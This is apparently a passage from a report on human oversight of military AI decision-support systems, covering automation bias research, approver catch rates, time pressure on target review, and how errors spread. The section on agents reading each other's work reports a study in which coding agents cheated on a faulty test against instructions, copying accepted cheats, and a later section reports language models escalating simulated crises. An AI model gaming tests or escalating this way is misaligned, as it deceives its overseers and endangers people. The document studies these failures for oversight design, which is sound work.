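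Independent research helps less than one might expect if the reviewer has already seen the answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found that people who researched a language model's answers online became more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones. In a separate experiment with 192 people and a model that was right 75% of the time, half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong but gave no overall advantage. A headquarters could do the same by having its assistant also make the best case that the truck belongs to a farmer. It should then measure f as well as c, because a good case against a correct match may persuade the officer to reject it.

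Some errors never reach the approver. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) contrasts a commander who sees several targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends with a commander whose options the software has narrowed before anyone knows there was a choice. The patrol report that the brigade's assistant filed as a duplicate is a small example of the second problem. The formula counts only wrong recommendations that somebody had the chance to reject, so a unit could have an excellent catch rate and still miss an ambush that its assistant left out.

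### Whether soldiers trust machines too much

Research on automation explains why approving may be harder than deciding. A 2014 analysis of 18 experiments compared systems that did more or less of a person's work, using rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and are positive when two things rise together. More automation went with better routine performance (0.51) and with worse performance when the automation failed and people had to take over (−0.34). The correlations were stronger, at 0.68 and −0.90, among experiments in which automation went from analysing information to choosing the action.

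These results do not show how many errors an approver would catch, because taking over after a breakdown is a different task from spotting a bad recommendation, and most participants were students. They do suggest that an officer who receives one route with an "approve" button may lack the knowledge they would have gained by comparing three routes.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested reliance on AI in a military setting with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, right or wrong at random, from what they believed was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with little background in AI had an estimated 20% chance of switching their answer after seeing the algorithm's advice, compared with 25% for those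 with a moderate background and 16% for those who knew most. Switching is an imperfect measure of bias, because a person who switches to a correct answer has used the advice well. Participants also answered before seeing the advice, whereas an approver usually sees the recommendation first.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. To measure bias more directly, they counted how often people abandoned their own answer for wrong AI advice that they could have checked by eye. The civilians did this in 9% of trials. Defense One reported that the cadets were less than half as likely to do it. The 9% appears to be a share of all trials, including those where the advice was right, so it does not mean that civilians caught 91% of errors.

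Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training and knowledge of AI may explain the gap. Another, simpler possibility is that the cadets were better at the task itself. In the practice rounds, before anyone gave advice, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52%, barely better than chance. People who can do the task have less reason to drop a correct answer. If this is the main cause, a unit would gain more from approvers who know vehicles, routes or networks than from a course on the limits of AI.

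An Israeli experiment found no automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a close copy of a real AI targeting system in two tests with 2,015 military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*. Yahli Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, argues that scholars have too often assumed, without testing it, that soldiers will rubber-stamp a machine's targets.

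This is the most realistic test of the group, and it is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically follow a computer's recommendations. But it doesn't establish the catch rate, because greater reluctance to approve strikes could raise f as much as c, as in the example of the officer with the lottery. The approval step filters out errors only if participants were more reluctant to approve bad strikes than good ones. Likewise, explanatory detail that makes people approve more strikes is useful only if the extra strikes are sound.

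Reviewers must also be able to act on their doubts. Four of the 30 defects the programmers recognised stayed in the code because nobody managed to fix them, and they count as misses under the definition of the catch rate. If a lieutenant spots a bad target but cannot refuse it, that is also a miss. A lieutenant who has the formal right to refuse, but must justify every refusal in writing and no approval, still has a reason to click "approve". Ingvild Bode, a scholar of military AI, warns that adding a person at the end of the process may give only the appearance of control. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) adds that people defer to machines more under pressure and stress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias seems to depend partly on accountability, as well as on the task and the interface.

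### Petrov and the Vincennes

Two cases from the 1980s show why being willing to overrule a machine is not enough. In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when its satellite system reported missiles coming from the United States. He correctly judged the report to be a malfunction and told his superiors it was a false alarm. Sharma retells the story in *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas*, drawing on Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, where it illustrates the value of a human in the loop.

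On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Some of the crew reported that the airliner was descending towards the ship, while the ship's own data showed it climbing. A stray signal that seemed to come from a military aircraft also misled them. The ship's Aegis combat system mainly supplied data such as height and course, and people had to decide what the aircraft was, so Kahn and colleagues simplify a little when they say that Aegis had correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this. But most of the data were right, and the crew would have done better to believe them.

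Both Petrov and the crew had only minutes, and both disregarded their equipment's readings. Petrov had reasons to doubt the warning that did not come from the satellites. A real first strike would probably have involved far more than the five missiles reported, the satellite system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. The crew also relied on an expectation, that an attack was likely in the middle of a battle, but it led them to misread correct data. In the formula, Petrov's decision counts as a caught error and the crew's as the wrongful rejection of a correct output.

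The Vincennes case also shows that rejecting a system's output is not always the safe choice. When an officer rejects a proposed strike, nobody fires by default. But the Vincennes crew discounted output that pointed towards holding fire, which led to the launch. A unit should therefore check what happens after a rejection before it treats a high f as only a nuisance. Neither story shows how often people get such decisions right, because both became famous for their outcomes.

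### How a unit could measure its own catch rate

A unit can measure its catch rate by mixing recommendations it knows to be wrong with real ones and counting how many of the wrong ones the approvers stop. Airport security uses a similar method when software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. A unit could also follow the programming experiment, in which the researchers chose each defect in advance and could therefore tell exactly who had found it.

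A brigade might start with drafts that its AI assistant wrote during a past exercise. Evaluators would alter a few so that a fuel truck goes to the wrong crossing, a unit appears in two places, or a screening company leaves before the attack. The approvers would know that the brigade plants errors, but not when. The software would need to block each planted draft from reaching a platoon even if someone clicks "approve", and log the missed error instead. The false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police shows why labeling the drafts "test" would not be enough.

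The kind of error matters as much as the number. In the programming experiment, people caught 75% of the defects in the billing task and 8% in the hardest one. If a system made 15 errors of the easy kind and 5 of the hard kind, approvers with those rates would catch about 12 of the 20. If it made 5 easy errors and 15 hard ones, they would catch about 5. A brigade that planted only obvious mistakes could report a high catch rate and still miss most real errors. The best models for planted errors are mistakes the assistant has already made, including ones whose supporting evidence looks consistent on the screen.

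A small test measures the catch rate only roughly. If approvers stop 14 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. With 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 79%. Planting 100 errors at a realistic rate of 2% takes 5,000 recommendations, which is more than many exercises produce. Planting them more densely is quicker but probably inflates the catch rate. In the programming experiment, the catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results, and one participant said that a failure had made them suspect a trap in the questions. A brigade could spread the test over several exercises and compare busy hours with quiet ones, since approvers may not have time to check when recommendations pile up.

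If people check better after learning what they missed, regularly planting errors and promptly telling reviewers which ones they missed might raise the catch rate as well as measure it. But the improvement in the experiment may have come partly from practice, and nobody knows how long it would last in a headquarters.

Planted errors can be used to measure c, but not e or f. To estimate those, the brigade could give a random sample of real recommendations, both approved and rejected, to officers with more time and separate sources. The correct recommendations among the rejected ones give an estimate of f. The brigade can use the errors among the approved ones to work backwards through the formula to e. If the audit suggests that 6 errors got through and the catch rate is 70%, the system must have made about 6 ÷ 0.3, or 20, errors.

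Approvers' confidence is a poor guide to how well they check, though asking them would take much less work. For 34 of the 43 silent defects they missed, the programmers had rated their confidence at four or five out of five when they handed in the work. Records of what approvers did are more useful, such as how long each draft stayed open and whether anyone consulted a source outside the assistant. Even these records need careful interpretation, because an officer who keeps a draft open for ten minutes may be thinking hard about it or doing something else.

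## Seeing when time pressure has turned recommendations into automatic execution

An officer can spend ten minutes on a draft only if the next one can wait. When recommendations arrive faster than the staff can check them, a headquarters can slide, without anyone deciding it should, from approving each one to letting the software act.

### Five stages from approval to none

Suppose an artillery headquarters has a decision support system that proposes targets, matches each to a gun and sends the fire order once an officer clicks "approve". The US Army's version of Maven Smart System works much like this. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) write in *Beyond Targeting*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that Maven automatically passes target details and fire orders to the artillery units once a human approves. Such software can already do most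 of what follows a decision, and it remains an adviser only because an officer must approve first. A headquarters can weaken that approval step in stages.

| Stage | What the officer does | If the officer does nothing | What pushes the unit onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approval of each item | Opens one target, then approves or refuses it | The target waits | Volume: unopened targets pile up |
| 2. Approval in batches | Approves a page of targets with one click | The page waits | Short staffing: at night nobody is free to click |
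| 3. Action unless vetoed | Watches a countdown and stops what looks wrong | The order goes out | Good past performance: after weeks with few vetoes, watching seems pointless |
| 4. Standing approval for a class | Decides in advance which kinds of target the software may engage | Orders within the class go out | Fear of a faster opponent: the commander keeps widening the class |
| 5. No approval | Reads the reports afterwards | Every order goes out | |

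Any of these pressures can act at any stage, and a unit may skip stages. The first two stages keep a human in the loop, and the third puts a human on the loop. At the fourth, the commander has approved a rule and never sees individual targets before the guns fire.

A later stage doesn't always involve less human judgment. A commander who spends a morning writing a narrow rule for enemy rocket launchers that have just fired may think harder than an officer who clicks through a thousand targets. Assessing human judgment therefore requires looking at both the stage and the time people actually spend on their decisions.

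Each step can look like a small change to office routine, which helps explain why nobody reviews it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover decision support systems. They blame a mistaken assumption that such systems preserve human judgment because they only shape the use of force. The artillery software would arguably fall under the directive at the third stage, when it would fire unless somebody stopped it. But the headquarters bought it to give advice, and adding a countdown on a busy night is unlikely to prompt anyone to send it for a weapons review.

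### How much time each target gets

The time available for checking a target follows from three numbers:

time per target = reviewers on duty × length of the period ÷ number of targets

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, so a single reviewer would have 86 seconds for each. With ten reviewers on duty at all times, each would have about 14 minutes per target. These staffing figures are hypothetical.

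Even 14 minutes is an upper limit. Keeping ten people on duty around the clock takes twenty people on 12-hour shifts, and more to cover meals and days off. The time falls to seven minutes if two reviewers must look at every target, or if half of the day's targets arrive within six hours.

The programmers that Dissanayake and colleagues tested took almost 11 minutes to catch and repair a hidden defect. By that measure, 14 minutes could allow a real check. In 86 seconds, an officer might manage one radio call to a patrol.

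If a proper check takes 30 minutes, ten reviewers on each shift can check 480 of 1,000 targets in a day, leaving 520 unchecked. The commander can add eleven reviewers to each shift, strike fewer targets, or accept shorter checks. Somebody senior has to decide on the first two, but the reviewers can shorten their checks without asking anyone.

Richard and colleagues describe this mechanism in a hypothetical system that continually proposes new tasks for units. The number of items each officer must watch depends on how fast the system produces them, not on how many the staff can handle, so officers have the least time to intervene when operations are busiest. They also cite research on people who supervise machines remotely, or several at once. In those studies, the time available was among the best predictors of how well a person took over, and often mattered more than experience. Approving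 targets is a different task, but time is unlikely to matter much less there.

### What Maven's tempo in Iran establishes

US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, according to a White House count cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). That averages about 342 a day, or one every four minutes. If ten reviewers had split the targets and worked around the clock, they would have had about 42 minutes for each one.

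This average may understate how long people spent on a target. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that planners identify and prepare many targets well before anyone strikes them, so officers may have had hours to examine some of the 13,000 in peacetime. But those checks can go out of date, as the strike on a school in Minab appears to show.

In his *Written Statement for the Record* to Congress, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven and a companion data platform with cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds" (Stanley, 2026). He also said that the time needed to synchronise targeting across the region had fallen from weeks to hours. The two figures presumably describe different steps, and neither measures how long a person spent considering a target. The process is both fast and careful if software drafts a strike in seconds and officers then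 study it for an hour, but if the whole process takes seconds, nobody has time to check the strike.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, has said that humans will "always make final decisions on what to shoot". Nilza Amaral of the British institute Chatham House fears that approval could become "a mere formality", according to Klare. Both could be right, because an officer who approves a strike without reviewing it has still formally made the final decision. The public figures show how many targets US forces struck, but not which of the five stages their headquarters had reached.

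Two of the pressures on reviewers are workload and the demand for speed. After a strike, Maven can read the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, so a quick round of strikes soon brings reviewers more work. Cooper also praised AI tools for helping leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". That speed matters when a missile launcher will drive away in ten minutes, or when network defenders face an intruder who is spreading between computers. It matters less for the 1,450 targets that the White House counted as part of Iran's industrial base, because a factory will normally still be there after an hour's checking, even if commanders want to keep up the overall pace so that Iran cannot rebuild.

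### Whether faster analysis leaves more time to decide

Speeding up the work before a decision can give people more time for the decision itself. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in 2022, a team of 20 from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The ratio of 100 to 1 is rough because it compares a demonstration with a real invasion. But if it is close, a headquarters could do far more checking than before. If it assigned 100 of the 1,980 people freed to review targets, in two 12-hour shifts of 50, each reviewer would have 72 minutes per target at a thousand targets a day.

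The old way of working also caused errors. Staffs at different commands have kept target lists for air strikes in spreadsheets and slides that they struggled to keep consistent, and a strike planned from the wrong version could hit civilians or friendly troops. A single shared list would prevent many of those mistakes. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, acknowledges that software could also help analysts combine several intelligence reports into a more accurate picture of a target.

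Officers may not get the extra time, because commanders have strong reasons to use it for more strikes. In 2003, one of the two CSET researchers watched General Tommy Franks grow frustrated because newly urgent targets had to wait three or four days for aircraft. The standard planning cycle for air strikes still takes 72 hours, and the study describes AI as a chance to shorten it.

Speeding up one task also creates more work at the next. Artillery that fires sooner runs out of shells sooner, so Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest that Maven keep an up-to-date draft ammunition order ready for a commander to review and send. The proposal is sensible and would leave the decision with the commander, but it would also add another stream of drafts to approve as quickly as the artillery fires. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, warns that under such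 time pressure judgment may become "procedural rather than reflective". The software does not make this inevitable, but a headquarters would have to set aside time for checking before the demand for more targets used it up.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

The most detailed allegation that officers came to approve recommendations automatically concerns Lavender, an Israeli system. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing Israeli intelligence sources, reported in +972 Magazine that Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination. According to the extract in Longreads (2024), early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without having to check why the system had chosen someone or look at the underlying intelligence. One source said they spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing,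 mainly to confirm that the person was male.

At that rate, one officer could check a thousand targets in five and a half hours. The check could also catch only one kind of error. It would stop a strike on a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but even a conscientious officer would approve a strike on a male baker wrongly marked as a fighter. On this account, an officer still approved each target, as at the first stage, but a standing approval for everyone on the list was what really authorized the strikes.

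B., a source quoted by Common Dreams, said that reviewers checked targets more fully at first but later needed to spend "just a few seconds" verifying each one. According to Truthdig's summary of the investigation, *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza*, the purpose was to remove the "human bottleneck" in assessing intelligence. In an earlier Middle East Eye report cited by The Conversation, an Israeli intelligence source called human review of every AI-generated target "not feasible at all". RUSI thinks the likely reasons for such hurried reviews are automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue.

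The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account. According to The Washington Times (2024), it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives and described its information systems as "merely tools for analysts". It said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it complies with international law and the IDF's own restrictions. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF said it strikes only military targets and follows the rules on proportionality and precautions, and described Lavender as "simply a database".

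*Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible. Both describe software that gathers data and people who look at the result, so the dispute is about how thoroughly those people checked. Officers can be under orders to examine every target and still spend only 20 seconds on each. Several insiders describe the same routine, which is meaningful evidence, but they are unnamed and nobody has verified their claims, as Fortune (2024) cautioned. Their testimony is better evidence that recommendations can turn into automatic execution than of how often this happened. Logs showing how long each file stayed open and how many targets the analysts refused would do much to settle the dispute.

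### The Washington hearing of September 2026

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing in Washington on what military AI means for human rights. Abraham's article became part of the hearing record. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control. Cooper and other officials can truthfully say that a person approves each strike, but this warning shifts the argument to whether that person has time to find a reason to refuse.

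The five listed witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. None came from a command that uses Maven, so none of them could say on a command's behalf how long its officers spend on a target.

One of the organisations, Human Rights Watch, wants a much broader remedy than slower approval. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), its briefing for United Nations talks in June, called for a moratorium on using AI as a basis for targeting. The moratorium would apply even to an officer with an hour to check every recommendation. That looks excessive if time pressure is the only problem, but more reasonable if one expects any limit on the pace of approval to fail in wartime, as the limits at the artillery headquarters did.

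### When a navy chooses automatic fire

Navies took a different route to automatic fire, adopting it openly for a threat that can leave a crew too little time to approve each shot. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that since the 1980s the Aegis system on American warships, like the Army's Patriot batteries, has been able to engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when its operators activate that function. Activating it gives standing approval for a class of targets, which is the fourth of the five stages.

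Suppose a missile skims the sea at 300 metres a second and the ship's radar first detects it 27 kilometres away. The crew has 90 seconds to respond, about the same as the 86 seconds the lone reviewer had for each of a thousand targets. More officers would not give the crew more time, because the missile's speed and distance set the limit. The reviewer's time is short because of a queue, so a second reviewer would double the time available for each target. A headquarters that cites air defence as a precedent for automatic strikes should therefore be able to explain why its own time is short. If the reason is the number of targets on its list, it could hire reviewers or strike fewer targets.

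Automatic air defence also has limits that a crew can state in advance. It responds to airborne objects approaching something the crew must protect, and people decide when to activate it and when to return to manual control. These limits reduce the risk but don't remove it, because a friendly aircraft that approaches in the same way is also in danger.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American policy group ARI, contrasts such tightly limited air defence with wider uses of autonomy. It argues that in those wider uses, having a human on the loop "collapses under realistic operational conditions" because supervisors cannot keep pace with the machine and come to rubber-stamp what it does. "Collapses" is a strong word, given that some of the experiments on military personnel found little deference to AI. The contrast is still useful, because a captain who activates an automatic mode knows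 that the ship now fires by itself, while an artillery commander whose staff added a countdown one night and widened it the next week may not realise that the guns now do the same.

### Warning signs in a unit's own records

A headquarters can use records its software probably already keeps to check whether time pressure is turning recommendations into automatic execution. The figures below are invented and cover four weeks at the artillery headquarters. For the whole period, its written orders require an officer to approve every target.

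| Week | Targets a day | Reviewers on duty | Time available per target | Typical time spent | Approved | Refusals with a recorded reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 3 | 72 minutes | 15 minutes | 94% | 24 of 25 |
| 2 | 240 | 3 | 18 minutes | 9 minutes | 97% | 35 of 50 |
| 3 | 480 | 2 | 6 minutes | 2 minutes | 99% | 9 of 34 |
| 4 | 960 | 2 | 3 minutes | 20 seconds | 99.8% | 0 of 13 |

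An approval rate close to 100% is the easiest sign to spot but also the easiest to misread. Richard and colleagues point out that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approving becomes a habit. An audit of a random sample of targets can separate the two by estimating e, the share of all targets that are wrong. If officers approve a share a of all targets, they can catch at most (1 − a) ÷ e of the errors, even if every refusal is correct.

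In the fourth week, officers refused 0.2% of targets. If the audit finds that 2% of targets were wrong, the officers caught at most a tenth of the errors. If it finds that only 0.1% were wrong, they could have caught every error, and the high approval rate would be a good sign. Richard and colleagues conclude that when officers approve almost everything, the system has effectively taken over the decision. That is reasonable to suspect at first, but it would be unfair to an officer who is right to refuse only one target in a thousand.

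Review times can also fall for harmless reasons, since people get quicker with practice and a better screen reduces searching. Time pressure is more likely to be the cause if they fall on days when the number of targets surges. Review times that barely vary are another bad sign. A careful reviewer would normally spend longer on a house in a crowded street than on a radar in the desert, so 20 seconds for both suggests that the officer is no longer considering their differences.

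In the fourth week, the officers had three minutes to check each target but used 20 seconds. They may have had other duties, or they may have kept the habits they formed under pressure. If habit is the cause, planting errors may do more to restore the longer checks than adding reviewers.

Richard and colleagues recommend recording both refusals and the reasons for them. A count of refusals alone cannot show whether the officers were exercising judgment. Thirteen refusals marked "wrong building" would point to a fault that engineers can fix, while thirteen with no reason given could all be accidental. Choosing a reason from a short menu would take a few seconds, and requiring one for approvals too would keep refusing from being harder than approving.

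A headquarters that has added a countdown also needs to know the share of orders that went out before anyone had opened the target's file. The approval rate can exclude these orders entirely, because nobody approved or refused them.

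## Estimating how far an error spreads before someone stops it

When software sends orders from a headquarters before anyone has read them, it can repeat a mistake until somebody notices and turns the software off. The number of repetitions depends on how fast the software acts and how long people take to stop it.

### The arithmetic of a runaway error

The number of actions a faulty system takes before a halt is:

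actions before a halt = action rate × (detection lag + time to decide + time to halt)

Suppose an agent sends 40 routes a minute to supply trucks across a theatre of war, and its map shows a destroyed bridge as intact. A driver's complaint reaches the duty officer after ten minutes, and the officer takes four minutes to decide that the agent is at fault and one minute to shut it off. The agent sends 600 routes in those 15 minutes. A clerk with the same map who sends one route a minute would send 15 in that time.

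| Who sends the routes | Routes a minute | Minutes until the halt | Routes sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| The agent | 40 | 15 | 600 |
| The agent, if the complaint arrives after 2 minutes instead of 10 | 40 | 7 | 280 |
| The agent, if the officer decides in 1 minute instead of 4 | 40 | 12 | 480 |

The formula counts actions, and how many of those cause harm depends on the fault. If only 5% of the routes cross the bridge, the agent misdirects about 30 trucks and the clerk probably misdirects one or none. But some faults, such as a wrong grid reference for the main depot, would make nearly every route wrong.

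An approval step limits the spread even if the officer catches nothing, as long as the officer must open and approve each route separately and has no "approve all" button. The trucks can then receive wrong routes only as fast as the officer approves them. An officer who approves one route a minute without reading it lets out 15 wrong routes in 15 minutes, the same number as the clerk.

Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security, makes a similar argument about weapons. It defines damage potential as the harm a failing system could do before a person could correct it. Damage potential depends on the time until correction and the speed of engagements, as in the formula, but also on how dangerous the weapon is, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel.

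Scharre compared weapons that could all use the same radar-seeking sensor. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy drone can search for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to come across a friendly or civilian radar, but it destroys itself on the first one it hits. A reusable drone with several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it had no missiles left. If the same drone needed approval for each shot, its operator could stop it after one mistake. Even without such approval, ammunition limits how many errors a weapon can make, whereas an agent that sends messages or edits records has no such limit unless somebody builds one in.

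### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its trading software kept placing orders for customers whose requests it had already filled. The software was conventional, not an AI agent, but few runaway errors have such a detailed public record. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, documented the error in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

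A technician copied new code to only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, customers' orders set off old code that no longer kept count of how many shares it had bought or sold, so it kept trading. It made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, or roughly 89,000 a minute.

Senior staff saw unusual holdings building up as soon as the market opened, so they spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do and doing it. They could not quickly tell where the holdings came from, and Knight had no procedure for such an incident. In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began running the old code too. This raised the action rate, which the formula assumes is steady.

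Knight could also have caught the fault before it did any damage. An internal system sent staff 97 emails identifying the error between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed the messages as alerts and staff did not usually read them. A headquarters that relies on its agent's log to shorten the detection lag should therefore check who reads the log and when.

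### Small error rates in long tasks

An agent that rarely makes a mistake on any one step can still fail often on a long task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that all 50 steps of a task succeed is 0.99^50, or about 60%. At 99.9% per step, it is about 95%.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and nobody repairs them. Agents do check their own work, and one that found and fixed half its errors would complete all 50 steps correctly about 78% of the time. Errors compound in the same way when human staffs work through long chains of steps.

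The effect of an error also depends on how early it occurs. If an agent retrieves the wrong sighting of a pickup truck at step 3, it can carry out all 47 later steps perfectly and still send the convoy down the wrong road. An AI adviser that made this mistake would give an officer one bad plan, but an agent that acts may have moved a drone, warned a neighbouring unit and rerouted the convoy before an officer finds the mistake. The officer then has to trace which of those actions depended on it.

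### Copies that share a fault

Many headquarters are likely to run copies of the same model, so a fault in one is probably a fault in all of them. Suppose 20 headquarters each have a 1% chance of misreading a certain kind of report. If 20 different officers read it and err independently, there is an 18% chance that at least one gets it wrong and almost no chance that all do. If 20 identical copies read it and react identically, there is a 1% chance that all of them get it wrong, and otherwise none does.

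The average number of errors is 0.2 in both cases. But when all 20 copies fail together, no neighbouring headquarters has the right picture and can raise the alarm, and the action rate in the formula is 20 times as high. Scharre makes this point about weapons, arguing that thousands of people are very unlikely to make precisely the same mistake in the same way. However, 20 simultaneous failures are easier to notice than one, and a single correction can repair them all. Real copies of a language model are also less uniform than this comparison assumes, because their answers vary somewhat at random and each works from different information.

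People can also share a fault if they share equipment and training. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first aircraft was a British Tornado, on 22 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer classified the descending jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just Iraq's. The Tornado's identification system, which should have marked it as friendly, had a fault that its crew did not know about.

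The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The Army trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet when its flight path changed. Scharre notes that the battery needed human approval to fire, so the approval step failed as well as the software.

Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby to give people a second look before anything fired. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, describes how this safeguard failed. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the subordinate batteries were in automatic mode, so making a launcher ready allowed it to fire. The interceptor found no missile at the end of the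 false track, and its seeker apparently locked on to a nearby American F-18.

Two of the 11 launches were wrong, which is a terrible rate, but the error did not spread far. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, counted 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot units, which gave millions of opportunities for a mistake. Scharre argues that a Patriot with nobody able to stop it could have shot down many more friendly aircraft, since the conditions behind the Tornado's loss could easily have recurred. That is plausible, especially as batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. But there are too few real cases to tell whether the next mistake would have come within an hour or a month.

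The research organisation CNA is less worried. Its *AI and Autonomy in War* argues that common fears about autonomy overlook the larger process within which armed forces use weapons, and it rates the risk of civilian deaths and friendly fire from these concerns as low. The Patriot record partly supports this view, because that process stopped the launches after the second loss. But the process also included the crews' training, which taught them to trust a computer that was wrong.

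### When one agent's output becomes another's input

Agents that read each other's work can spread a fault that each would rarely show alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to write programs, and one of the tests that checked their code was faulty. Passing that test required cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the problem.

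Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that saw a shared record of the system accepting a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. They may have cheated partly because the record made it seem allowed and partly because it showed them how, since it also contained working code that passed the test.

Rejecting a cheat did not always stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw them in the record went on to cheat. A note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. If a headquarters marks an agent's bad shortcut "rejected" in a shared log, other agents may therefore still copy it. Deleting the entry, or keeping it where only people can read it, would probably be safer.

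Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. The share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. In a separate team experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if a record showed a cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat carried no label.

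Some results are more reassuring. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models tested, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, every agent followed the rules. A new agent that took over with only written notes from one that had seen an accepted cheat was barely more likely to cheat than usual, so replacing agents between tasks might contain some faults. However, all the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the figures do not show how quickly a false report would spread among agents in a headquarters.

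### Opposing systems that react to each other

An enemy's systems also react to an agent's actions, and the side running the agent cannot turn those systems off. Suppose an agent wrongly switches on a radar near a border. The other side's software classifies this as preparation for an attack and moves a missile battery, which the first agent then reports as a threat. If each side's software responds within 10 seconds, the two can make 90 moves in the 15 minutes it took to stop the truck-routing agent. Many of the later moves may be reasonable responses to the other side's last move, so an officer looking only at the latest one might not see an error.

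Stock markets had a similar problem on 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. An early official report blamed the interaction between one automated sale of shares and high-speed trading programs, and US prosecutors later charged a trader with manipulating the market. Scharre concludes that the cause remains disputed but that automated trading at least made the fall worse.

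Forces on the same side can also provoke each other into attacking by mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot mistook it for an enemy system and destroyed it, killing no one. With enough time and a working link, the pilot could presumably have found out whose radar it was by asking the battery. Opponents in a crisis can also ask each other what is happening, but they have less reason to believe the answer.

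### Crises played by language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of what happens when language models choose the moves on every side of a simulated crisis. Eight imaginary nations interacted for 14 simulated days. In each run, one model played all eight, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated in some form, often suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

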